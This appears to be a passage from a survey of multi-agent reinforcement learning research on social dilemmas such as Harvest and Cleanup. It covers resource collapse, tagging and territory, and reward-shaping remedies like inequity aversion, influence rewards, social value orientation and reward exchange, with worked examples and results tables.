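Even without rivals, restraint is not always worthwhile. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, showed that wiping out a small stock can be the best choice when the interest rate is higher than the rate at which the resource can grow. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 works like an interest rate of about 1 per cent a step, and γ = 0.9 like one of about 11 per cent. The plus-shaped patch with one apple left grows by about 4 per cent a step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 should let it recover, but one with γ = 0.9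 should take the apple and move on.

### The last apple in a patch

Suppose a patch has one apple left, and taking it gains 1 but destroys future growth worth 6. The figure of 6 is roughly right for the plus-shaped patch with γ = 0.99. That patch takes about 59 steps on average to get back to three apples. Its supply of 0.10 apples a step is then worth about 10, or about 6 after discounting for the wait.

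| Who is deciding | Gain from taking the apple | Own share of the loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone agent | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| One of twelve equal sharers | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The group of twelve still loses 5 in total, but the agent that takes the apple gains. With these numbers, it would break even in a group of six. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made the same calculation for a herder adding an animal to a shared pasture.

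The value of 0.5 for leaving the apple is also optimistic, because it assumes that the other eleven agents will leave it too. *Melting Pot 2.0* explains the dilemma by the risk that they won't. A lone agent has no reason to take the last apple except near the end of an episode, but an agent with rivals may take it to keep one of them from taking it first.

Perolat and colleagues note that in commons problems, an individual typically does better by taking more, whatever the others do. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, found otherwise in their version of Harvest. They drew Schelling diagrams in which the cooperators were agents trained on a shared reward and the defectors were agents trained on their own rewards. On an open map, a single defector did severe damage by taking the last apples in patches. Yet an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, so the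 game had fear but no greed.

Discounting may account for the difference. The plus-shaped patch would produce about 94 apples in the rest of a 1,000-step episode. Without discounting, one agent's twelfth of those is worth nearly 8 apples, far more than the 1 gained by taking the last apple. Guo and colleagues compared average rewards over whole episodes, so a late apple presumably counted as much as an early one. An agent that discounts future rewards can do better by taking the last apple, even when the others hold back.

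Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, also found that restraint can be an equilibrium, meaning that selfish agents would have no reason to abandon it. In their simulation, four agents opened and closed valves on a shared water supply. When the agents learned independently, the estimated game had one equilibrium in which all four showed restraint and another in which only two did, but both were unstable. A good outcome is hard to reach in Harvest because one agent that does not hold back can ruin it for everyone.

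### Four measures of a group

The total number of apples collected does not show how the agents shared them or whether any were left. Perolat and colleagues therefore defined four measures, which Gallego later gave to a language model as scores. Suppose N agents play for T steps and agent i's total reward is Rᵢ.

- Efficiency is the sum of all the agents' rewards divided by T, or the number of apples the group collects per step.
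- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ). It equals 1 if everyone collects the same amount and 1/N if one agent collects everything.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which an agent collects its apples, averaged over the agents.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step. If three of twelve agents are out at any given time, it equals 9.

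Sustainability is about 500 if the agents harvest steadily throughout a 1,000-step episode, and about 250 if they harvest steadily but run out of apples halfway through. The measure depends only on when the agents collect apples, so a group that picked almost nothing until step 900 would score very well. It therefore has to be read together with efficiency.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

For about the first 900 episodes, apples remained plentiful. The agents at first wandered at random and picked whatever they came across, which left enough apples for the patches to regrow. Efficiency was already close to its highest level. The agents then learned to head for denser patches. Tagging brought them no benefit, so they soon stopped doing it, and peace rose. Perolat and colleagues call this phase "naïvety".

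The second phase, "tragedy", began when each agent had learned to pick apples as fast as it could, which left the patches no time to recover. At the worst point, all the apples were gone by about halfway through an episode and none could grow back. The agents were then collecting less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random.

Returns fell because every agent had become more skilful. The sustainability measure helps to distinguish this from a failure of the learning algorithm, which could also lower returns. Sustainability had been declining since the start of training and dropped sharply at the collapse, as agents collected their apples earlier and earlier in the episode.

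Janssen and Ostrom (2008) found in *TURFS in the lab* that people also exhaust such a resource when they cannot talk to one another. When participants in their video-game commons could talk, they made informal rules.

The harvest in the commons game began to recover at about episode 1,500, although the agents could never talk to each other. They had learned that tagging a rival when very few apples were left stopped it from taking them. Agents in Gathering also fired more when apples were scarce, but the researchers had set that scarcity, whereas the agents in the commons game caused it themselves.

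With more training, the agents also began tagging one another when apples were less scarce. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their pre-collapse levels. Perolat and colleagues call this phase "maturity". In an example recorded after 3,900 episodes of training, the apples lasted for the whole episode.

### Why tagging helped

Tagging helped because it reduced the number of agents harvesting at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a healthy map can grow up to 1 apple a step and each active agent picks 0.1. Twelve agents try to take 1.2 a step, more than the map can replace. If they exhaust it by step 500, they have collected at most 600 apples, or 50 per agent. Eight agents take 0.8 a step, which the map can sustain, and collect 800 over the full 1,000 steps. That averages about 67 for each of the twelve agents, including those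 sitting out.

Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so keeping four agents out at any given time takes about one hit every six steps. If the eight active agents share the shooting equally, each needs to hit someone only about once every 50 steps.

An agent that tags a rival gains because it can pick apples the rival would have taken. The patches recover as a side effect, so no agent has to aim for recovery. All agents still in play benefit from it, including those that spent no time tagging.

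Perolat and colleagues tested the explanation by training agents without the tagging beam. These agents often used up the apples before the end of an episode, and their final sustainability was considerably lower than with tagging. The beam was the agents' only way to limit the harvest, so the result does not show that conflict is necessary when the users of a commons can make rules.

Later papers describe the third phase differently. *Gossip Agents* (2026) says the resource lasts because agents exclude competitors, not because they voluntarily restrain themselves. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), Caftory, Zemach and colleagues write that agents come to harvest more sustainably, balancing immediate reward against preserving the commons. The experiment without the beam supports the first account, since restraint alone did not produce the same recovery. But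 none of the four measures records how often an agent leaves the last apple in a patch, so they cannot rule out some restraint among the agents still in play. An agent that has driven its rivals away also has more reason to hold back, as the lone agent did.

### Territory and inequality

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to test whether an agent would start to conserve apples once it could exclude others. That agent learned to guard a territory. It moved around a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. It kept a healthy supply of apples inside its territory, while the other eleven agents exhausted most of the rest of the map.

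The agent with the beam was in nearly the same position as the lone agent in the last-apple example. If it left an apple unpicked, it would probably be the one to collect what grew back. Economists make the same argument for private ownership, and Hardin wrote that private property, or something like it, prevents the tragedy. The experiment supports this for the land inside the territory, but it also shows that the other agents were worse off because they had to share what was left.

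In the next experiment, all the agents had the beam and the researchers changed the walls. They built four maps:

| Map | How easily one agent can keep others out | Lead of the most successful early agent |
|---|---|---|
| Walled regions with one entrance each | easily | temporary |
| The same, with denser apples in one region | easily | lasting |
| Walled regions with extra entrances | less easily | none |
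| No interior walls | least easily | none |

The first, third and fourth maps had the same apples in the same places, so differences between them came from the walls. Inequality was greater on the maps where regions had only one entrance. The first agent to learn to guard a region could collect most of the reward for a long time.

Perolat and colleagues also checked whether the same agent stayed ahead. For each map, they picked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes and followed its reward afterwards. The other agents eventually caught up on the basic one-entrance map, but never did on the map with one richer region, where apples were denser and grew back faster.

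*Melting Pot 2.0* includes a version of the game with rooms that a single player can defend. According to its documentation, guarding a room turns a difficult group problem into a separate, easier problem for each owner. In principle, the agents could collect as many apples and share them more equally by taking turns, but the developers had never seen agents learn this on their own.

### Too much tagging

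If tagging saved the apples, even more of it might have made the group better off. To examine this, Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to compare policies that tag with policies that do not. They estimated the average return of each kind of policy for different numbers of non-taggers, both early and late in training.

After 500 episodes, replacing one of the other taggers with a non-tagger reduced an agent's return, whether or not that agent tagged. Apples were still plentiful at this stage, so the return probably fell because the replacement left more agents free to harvest.

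After 3,000 episodes, tagging gave an agent a higher return than not tagging, no matter how many other agents tagged, so the Nash equilibrium was for every agent to tag. But the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not tag. Some tagging kept the number of harvesters down, while too much presumably wasted time and kept too many agents out of play.

The agents had escaped one social dilemma but now faced another, because each still did better by tagging even though the group would have gained if several had stopped. When the number of taggers was best for the group, a non-tagger earned less than a tagger, so the agents would have needed a way to decide who stopped tagging or to compensate those who did.

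Late in training, once there were more than five non-taggers, adding another raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. This fits the run with a single tagger. Taggers can defend their patches and benefit from having fewer rivals that can tag, while non-taggers have to share the unprotected apples with one more competitor.

As in any estimated game, this equilibrium might not hold against a policy that the researchers left out, such as tagging only agents that take the last apple.

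### The same game with another learning algorithm

Caftory and colleagues repeated the experiment almost a decade later. With deep Q-networks, the algorithm used in 2017, the agents again exhausted the apples and then recovered. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer and now more common algorithm, the agents exhausted the apples and never recovered, even with different settings and prolonged training. In both cases, agents received a reward of 1 for each apple and no other reward.

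One difference between the two algorithms is that PPO learns only from what the agents have just done, while a deep Q-network also learns from older experience stored in a replay buffer. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once greedy harvesting takes over, PPO agents see little except its results and have no examples from which to learn anything better. Stored experience from before the collapse might prevent this.

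Random actions are another possible reason. The 2017 Q-learning agents continued to choose a tenth of their actions at random, including firing the beam, so they would have kept finding out by accident what happened when they tagged a rival. PPO agents usually act less randomly as training goes on, and Caftory and colleagues reduced the bonus that encouraged theirs to explore. An experiment that varied the stored experience and the random actions separately could distinguish these explanations.

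This replication's evidence for the recovery is also weaker than its evidence for the collapse, because Caftory and colleagues show only one run with Q-learning. They found that Q-learning needed many more training steps to stabilize.

Guo and colleagues' results with PPO are consistent with a collapse that does not reverse. On their open map, agents trained on their own rewards had an average return of 67 and left about one apple, while agents trained on a shared reward had an average return of 420 and left about 24 apples.

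Rooms that an agent could defend did not help much either. On a map with two of these rooms, the selfish agents' return was 71, compared with 338 under the shared reward. However, all the agents in Guo and colleagues' main training curves used one shared policy network, which may make territories harder to learn because no agent can learn to guard a room before the others do.

Perolat and colleagues concluded that trial and error alone may sometimes be enough to manage a commons, even when agents cannot bargain or reason about one another. The PPO results are consistent with this, but they suggest that success can depend on the learning algorithm, since self-interested agents trained with PPO kept exhausting the apples that Perolat's agents had learned to preserve.

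Pretorius and colleagues likewise found that the algorithm affected agents' behavior in their water game, which has no tagging. Agents generally learned to close their valves more often as the water supply refilled more slowly. At the slowest rate, however, agents trained with three of the four algorithms without a communication channel showed much less restraint than at the next slowest rate, and they drained the supply.

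### Expected collapse, unexpected recovery

The collapse belongs under (b). The lone agent had the same objective as each of the twelve agents, an apple reward with a discount factor of 0.99, but it learned to conserve the apples. Depletion therefore cannot be predicted from the objective alone.

Depletion is the natural forecast once we know the regrowth rule and that each agent has eleven self-interested rivals. An agent that bears only a twelfth of the loss gains by taking the last apple, and has even more reason to do so if a rival would otherwise take it. Even if mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, twelve agents that start by acting at random and cannot communicate are unlikely to reach it together when one greedy agent can ruin it. Later experiments tested the effect of group size more directly by varying the number of agents. Only running the training could show that the collapse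 would begin around episode 900.

The recovery belongs under (c). Anyone who knew the Gathering results could have guessed that the agents would fight once apples became scarce, but it was much harder to foresee that fighting would bring the harvest back above its original level. The agents might have wasted their time shooting while the remaining apples disappeared, or never have learned to shoot well enough to protect a patch. The PPO agents had the same apple reward and discount factor as the 2017 agents but stayed in the collapsed state, so the objective and the rules alone did not determine whether the harvest recovered.

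The results on territory divide the same way. Economic theory already predicted that an agent able to exclude others would conserve its own patch, and that walls with a single entrance would increase inequality, so these results belong under (b). Which of the twelve identical learners got the best region depended on luck early in training, so that belongs under (c). How long its lead would last also belongs there, although the richer region gave some reason to expect a longer lead.

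## Cleanup, 2018: free-riding and attempts to prevent it by changing preferences

An agent can cooperate in Harvest just by leaving some apples unpicked. Hughes and colleagues studied it alongside a new game, Cleanup, in which cooperation takes work. Apples grow in Cleanup's orchard only if some agent leaves it to clean a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Self-interested agents mostly left the river dirty. Hughes and colleagues then added penalties resembling envy and guilt to the agents' rewards, and others have since tried many more ways of changing those rewards.

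### The river and the orchard

Five agents play Cleanup, and each gets a reward of 1 for every apple it picks. At each step, a new piece of waste appears in the river with probability 0.5. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing once it covers 40 per cent of the river. Every episode starts with waste just above that level, so no agent can earn a reward until an agent cleans some of it up.

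To keep the amount of waste in the river steady, the group has to remove about one piece every two steps, or 500 over a 1,000-step episode. An agent cleans by firing a short-range beam at the waste, so it has to leave the orchard and can't pick apples while cleaning. Whoever is in the orchard can pick the apples that grow as a result.

Agents can also fine one another with a beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fired and 50 from the target's, while a miss subtracts nothing. Hughes and colleagues also used this beam in their version of Harvest, where it replaced the beam that removed agents from play. A fined agent can keep harvesting, so fines can protect the apples only if agents learn from them to behave differently. Each fine also lowers the group's total reward by the value of 51 apples.

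### A definition for many players

The definition of a sequential social dilemma in Gathering and Wolfpack relied on a two-by-two payoff table. For larger groups, Hughes and colleagues based it on the two curves of a Schelling diagram. Let C(k) be the average return of a player that cooperates when k of the other N − 1 players also cooperate, and let D(k) be its return if it defects instead. A Markov game, together with a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting ones, is a sequential social dilemma if

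- C(N − 1) > D(0), so that universal cooperation beats universal defection;
- C(N − 1) > C(0), so that universal cooperation beats being the only cooperator;
- and either D(k) > C(k) when k is small, which is fear, or D(k) > C(k) when k is large, which is greed, or both.

With two players, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are R, S, T and P. The earlier condition 2R > T + S, which ruled out games where two players do best by taking turns exploiting each other, has no counterpart here. Its absence suits Cleanup, where a group needs only a few cleaners at a time and can do well by rotating the job.

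Hughes and colleagues also call both games intertemporal, meaning that defecting always gives an agent the most reward over a short enough period, and the harm to the group comes later.

To draw the curves, the researchers needed agents that reliably cooperated or defected. Ordinary training would not produce them, so the researchers altered the games. In Cleanup, they removed the cleaning beam from some agents, which could then only free-ride, and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. The returns of these agents satisfied the definition in both games.

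The rules of Cleanup make it resemble Chicken. If nobody cleans, no apples grow and D(0) is zero. Cleaning takes time but carries no penalty, so a lone cleaner can't earn less than zero, and it earns more if it gets back to the orchard in time to pick a few apples. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that in both diagrams even exploited cooperators earn more than agents do when everybody defects. Each agent therefore has a selfish reason to clean if nobody else will, but would rather another agent did it.

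### What self-interested agents learned

Hughes and colleagues' agents did badly in both games when apples were their only reward. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) reported the same failure in more detail in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. Their selfish agents began with negative returns because they fined one another constantly. They soon learned to stop but never learned to keep the river clean, and the group's total return in Cleanup ended at about −10.

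Selfish agents do better in Cleanup in pairs than in groups of five. Wei, Ogura and colleagues trained pairs of agents for *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2022). In all ten runs with selfish agents, one agent cleaned while the other picked apples. This is an equilibrium of Chicken, in which one player cooperates and the other defects.

Free-riding by all five agents is partly a failure of learning. An agent that cleans shares the new apples with four others, so it collects fewer of them itself. The apples also appear later and in another part of the map, which makes it hard for the agent to connect them with its cleaning.

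### Adding envy and guilt

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they are behind or ahead. In their model of inequity aversion, player i's satisfaction with a set of payoffs r₁, …, r_N is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The α term penalizes an agent for having less than others (envy), and the β term penalizes it for having more (guilt). Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose a free-rider has 4 and the four other agents have 0.

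| | Gaps to the other four agents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The free-rider's guilt | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.05/4 × 16 = 0.2 |
| Each other agent's envy | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 5/4 × 4 = 5 |

The model was made for games with a single round of payoffs. In a Markov game, one agent may pick an apple at step 10 and another at step 11, and a comparison at either step alone would make one of them look rich and the other poor. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared smoothed rewards, running totals in which old rewards gradually fade:

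eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how fast past rewards fade from the totals. At every step, each agent can see everyone's total and receives its actual reward minus the envy and guilt calculated from these totals.

Smoothing makes a β of 0.05 much stronger than it looks, because each apple adds to the agent's penalty at every step until it has faded from the agent's total. If γλ is 0.95, one apple adds 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 to the sum of the agent's totals over time. As long as the agent stays ahead of all the others, the apple therefore adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to its penalties before discounting, which cancels the reward for the apple.

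Envy can make an agent willing to fine another agent even when doing so lowers its own reward. In the example, suppose an agent with envy but no guilt fines the free-rider. It no longer envies the free-rider, but its own total drops to −1, so it now slightly envies the other three agents. Its penalty falls from 5 to 5/4 × 3 = 3.75. This reduction of 1.25, at the first step alone, is more than the 1 it gave up to impose the fine. A purely selfish agent would gain nothing directly by imposing the fine.

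### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues found that the two penalties helped in different games:

| Added penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | large improvement when all five agents had it | small improvement when all five agents had it |
| Envy | no improvement | large improvement, even when only one agent in five had it |

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents settled into a pattern in which two of them did most of the cleaning. Cleaning is the quickest way to reduce guilt in this game because it grows apples for the others to pick. But guilt can't start the cleaning by itself, because when nobody cleans, everyone has nothing and there is no inequality to penalize. The first apples have to come from agents that clean some waste while still acting more or less at random. The agents that pick those apples then get ahead of the others and start to incur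 the guilt penalty.

Envy led agents to fine whoever was ahead. This is useful in Harvest, where a fine can come right after greedy picking and the fined agent only has to stop. In Cleanup, a fine makes staying in the orchard less attractive but doesn't make cleaning more attractive, and the fined agent still has to learn that cleaning would help.

In Harvest, the envious agents kept the apples going for longer, but they lost so much reward to fines that the group's return rose by much less than the number of apples it ate. Guilt helped less in Harvest because an agent's lead over the others changes quickly with the positions of the apples, so it is a poor guide to whether the agent is overharvesting.

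The model also reproduces envy's harmful side. Hughes and colleagues built a two-player game in which the poorer agent could press a button that destroyed the other's uncollected apples. Envious agents pressed it, but selfish agents never did because they had nothing to gain.

### Delivering the penalty late

Hughes and colleagues next delayed the added penalties. Late guilt no longer raised returns in Cleanup, and late envy no longer helped in Harvest.

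A late penalty still lowers the total reward from free-riding over the episode, although discounting shrinks the penalty somewhat. If guilt had worked only by making free-riding less rewarding, much of its benefit should have survived the delay. The result suggests instead that guilt helps with credit assignment. An agent that stays in the orchard while the river fills with waste normally loses reward much later, when the apples run out, and by then it has taken many other actions that could equally be the cause. Prompt guilt penalizes the agent while it is still picking apples that others are not getting.

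A delayed penalty can also discourage cleaning, because it may arrive after the agent has gone to the river. The test therefore shows that the penalty has to come promptly, but it does not show how much of the original benefit came from better credit assignment and how much from the change in payoffs.

A later experiment supports the credit-assignment account. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, gave agents in Cleanup a penalty for cleaning less than the group average and a much smaller one for cleaning more. By the end of training, these penalties were tiny compared with the reward from apples. They seem to have mattered mainly earlier, by steering the agents towards cleaning long enough to discover its benefits.

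### Guilty agents can be exploited

Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since guilt produced cooperation in Cleanup only when the whole group had it. A selfish agent among guilty agents could keep picking apples without penalty while the others cleaned.

Their algebra shows why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns c and a defector earns more, d, and that x members of a large group of N cooperate. The average payoff is then d − (d − c)x/N, which puts a defector ahead of the average by (d − c)x/N. If guilt costs the defector g times this lead, cooperating pays better only when

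g × x/N > 1

With g = 2, a guilty agent does better by cooperating only if more than half the group already cooperates. Otherwise it does better by free-riding, because when most agents free-ride, a free-rider is ahead of few others and guilt has little effect. Guilt therefore creates a tipping point in Cleanup that the apple reward alone does not.

Such preferences would also be hard to sustain if agents could change them, because other agents can exploit those who hold them. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which simulated evolution, running as an outer loop around the learning process, set the strength of agents' social preferences. Altruistic preferences did not evolve when selection depended on the apples each agent collected, but could evolve when it depended on the group's success.

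### Rewarding influence

Comparing rewards also requires every agent to know what the others have earned. Jaques and colleagues avoided this by rewarding agents for influencing one another's actions. At each step, an agent considers what else it could have done and how another agent would have responded. Its extra reward is the difference between the other agent's action probabilities given what it actually did and the average of those probabilities over all the things it might have done. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If an agent's move raises the chance that a neighbour turns right from 0.5 to 0.9, and the neighbour's only alternative is to turn left, the divergence is

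0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

Jaques and colleagues tried three versions. In one, agents influenced others through their actions, and in another through messages. In the third, each agent estimated its influence with a learned model of the others, so it did not need access to their policies. These were the group's final returns:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
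| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat ordinary learners in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. In one Cleanup run, an influencing agent learned to move only when it saw an apple. The other agents could infer from its movements whether there were apples outside their view, so it influenced where they went.

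This reward does not depend on whether the group benefits, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might gain influence in harmful ways. Blocking a neighbour's path or firing at it also changes what the neighbour does next. The gains in these two games are evidence that useful influence was easier to learn there, but they may not carry over to other games.

### When everyone is an altruist

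A more direct remedy is to make agents care about the others' rewards. Jaques and colleagues trained agents that valued the other agents' apples nearly as much as their own. The group's return rose, but the researchers found no solution in Cleanup with a return above 20 in which every agent earned something.

McKee and colleagues found similar inequality with another preference, social value orientation. They express the split of rewards between an agent and its group as an angle:

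θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent with a reward of 4 when the others average 1 has an angle of 14 degrees, and an equal split gives 45 degrees. Each agent has a preferred angle, from 0 for a selfish agent to 90 for a pure altruist, and is penalized for how far the actual angle is from it. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode.

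| Population | Return in Cleanup | Equality in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, averaging 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

Agents that wanted an equal split achieved almost nothing, presumably because a group with no apples is already equal. Pure altruists did clean. Each wanted the others to have the apples, but some of them had to eat, so most specialized in cleaning and a few in eating.

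McKee and colleagues attribute the success of the mixed groups to their diversity, but they did not train a population in which every agent was at 75 degrees. The only average at which they trained both mixed and uniform groups was 45 degrees, and both kinds failed in Cleanup. Some of the gain at 75 degrees may therefore come from strong but incomplete altruism rather than from diversity. In their version of Harvest, the uniform altruists had the highest return (1,552.7, against 1,167.9 for the best mixed groups), though they shared it very unequally.

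Wei and colleagues tried to cure this inequality by combining altruism with a taste for fairness. An agent in their scheme maximises

u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where "own" and "other's" are expected returns and α now stands for selfishness. With ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. In Cleanup, they used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. The effect is easy to see when two agents have 10 apples to divide:

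| Own return, other's return | Value with ρ = 1 | Value with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 10 | 7 | 1.7 |

An altruistic agent with no preference for fairness would most like the other agent to have everything, so two such agents can't both get the outcome they prefer. With ρ = 0.2, both agents prefer an equal split.

In a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten when they had the combined preference, but in only two when they had inequity aversion. Pairs with the combined preference collected 0.31 apples a step, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs and 0.18 for pairs that simply shared all rewards. In the normal version, both agents with the combined preference cleaned in only six runs, so the division of labour is harder to change when one cleaner is enough. Wei and colleagues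 tested Cleanup only with two agents, which leaves out the difficulty of getting anyone to start cleaning in a group of five. Their pairs also did better than the alternatives in Harvest, but that comparison used a single random seed. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) also tests a fairness objective in Cleanup, at several levels of altruism.

### People at the river

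Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. People cleaned little when the other players all looked alike and their cleaning records were hidden. They cleaned much more, and their groups earned more, when each player had a distinct colour and everyone could see how much each had cleaned.

Agents with the reputation penalties showed the same difference. The design made this match likely, because the penalties depend on the group's cleaning record, which the researchers corrupted in the anonymous condition. The researchers had also chosen cleaning as the behavior for the agents to compare. Both people and agents organized the work by taking turns at the river, though they could have divided it into territories. This second match is more telling because the researchers did not build it in.

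The researchers suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than dividing up the river. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the apples soon thin out unless another agent replaces it, so its return is a reliable cue to start cleaning. Five agents moving at random will almost never each stay in a separate stretch of river, so they get no chance to learn that this would work too.

### Unequal agents and changing rewards

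Preferences about equality are based on the assumption that agents with equal rewards have behaved equally well. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested what happens when this is false. In their version of Harvest, which uses a time-out beam, five agents got a reward of 1.5 for each apple and five got 0.5. The second group earned less even when they behaved just like the first.

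With inequity aversion, the poorer agents received such large penalties that they stopped moving and left the apples to the richer agents. With social value orientation, which was meant to produce cooperation, the poorer agents kept moving but aimed their beams at the richer ones, because removing one of them narrowed the gap.

Demir and colleagues' main remedy was to rescale each agent's smoothed reward, e, to its own range, replacing e with (e − lowest e so far)/(highest e so far − lowest e so far). An agent whose smoothed reward is 1 and has ranged from 0 to 2 then counts as equal to one whose smoothed reward is 3 and has ranged from 0 to 6. They also gave the social penalties more weight for agents with more power over the environment, and had agents pass on estimates of one another's success so that no agent needed to see everyone's rewards. With these changes, the poorer agents no longer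 singled out the richer ones, and returns rose. The changes also helped in Coins, a two-player game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player.

The adjusted measure's range includes only what an agent has experienced, so an agent that others have always kept poor would have a low maximum and might look well off. The researchers had to choose the extra weights by hand, and they did not test the measure in Cleanup.

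Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied rewards that change in size during training. In their method, DRIVE, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and this difference is moved from one agent's reward to the other's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the exchange swaps the payoffs of a defector and the cooperator it exploits. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, an agent facing a cooperator then gets 3 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and one facing a defector gets 4 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases, even if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten.

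Another method, in which agents give one another tokens of fixed value, did about as well as DRIVE while rewards stayed the same but usually failed when rewards changed. A token worth 1 is too small to offset a gain of 10 from defecting. DRIVE maintained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and a 12-agent Harvest, apart from brief dips when rewards shrank almost to zero.

Inequity aversion also did poorly in these tests, but changing rewards were probably not the main cause, because it failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma even before the rewards changed. Altmann and colleagues used the 2018 values, α = 5 and β = 0.05. Exploiting a cooperator there gives a reward 1 higher than cooperating with it, and guilt at β = 0.05 subtracts only 0.15.

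DRIVE depends on agents replying honestly. Altmann and colleagues note that an agent could send false replies, which would penalise neighbours that had done nothing wrong. An agent calculates guilt for itself from rewards it can see, whereas DRIVE's exchange lets other agents lower its reward by lying.

### Predictable free-riding, unpredictable remedies

Free-riding in Cleanup is not a type (a) outcome, because the agents' objective does not determine whether an agent will clean. That objective is again just a reward for apples and a discount factor. A selfish agent paired with one other agent sometimes became a cleaner and sometimes a free-rider.

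The finding that selfish agents clean too little belongs under (b). It follows from the rules, because a cleaner does all the work and shares the apples with everybody in the orchard. The near-total failure of five agents belongs under (c). A lone cleaner earns more than nothing, so one would expect at least some cleaning from the payoffs, and the pairs did some. Predicting the failure would have required knowing how hard it is for agents to learn that a clean river leads to apples later.

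The added preferences were attempts to write an objective that would lead to cooperation. None of them moved cooperation into (a), because the same guilt penalty worked well in Cleanup but poorly in Harvest, and it failed in Cleanup when too few agents had it. Some of the failures were foreseeable under (b). A selfish agent can exploit guilty ones, and an agent penalized for being behind has a reason to attack those ahead if that closes the gap. Other failures belong under (c), such as when poorer agents stopped moving or when guilt came too late to help. The formula for inequity aversion gives the size of each penalty, but the agents' success also depended on what they happened to be doing when the penalty arrived.

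## Agents that anticipate each other's learning, 2017 to 2026

The remedies tested in Cleanup changed the agents' rewards. Another line of research instead changes how the agents learn or whom they learn with. Most of its experiments use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two selfish learners can end up defecting permanently or cooperating in almost every round.

### Why independent learners end up defecting

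Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each agent got −1 a round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the cooperator got −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. The agents remembered only the previous round, so each policy consisted of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes.

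The folk theorem implies that the repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. In one, both agents always defect and get −2 a round. In another, both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, and get −1 a round. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which equilibrium a pair of learners will reach.

Cooperation pays only if the partner responds to it. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates, and with probability b after it defects. Cooperating costs the agent 1 now and raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by a − b, so it pays when

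2γ(a − b) > 1

With the γ of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, cooperating earns more reward than defecting only if a − b is greater than 0.52. If a and b are random numbers between 0 and 1, that happens about 11 per cent of the time, so a learner that has just started will usually get more reward by defecting. Once it defects regardless of what its partner does, the partner has no reason to cooperate either.

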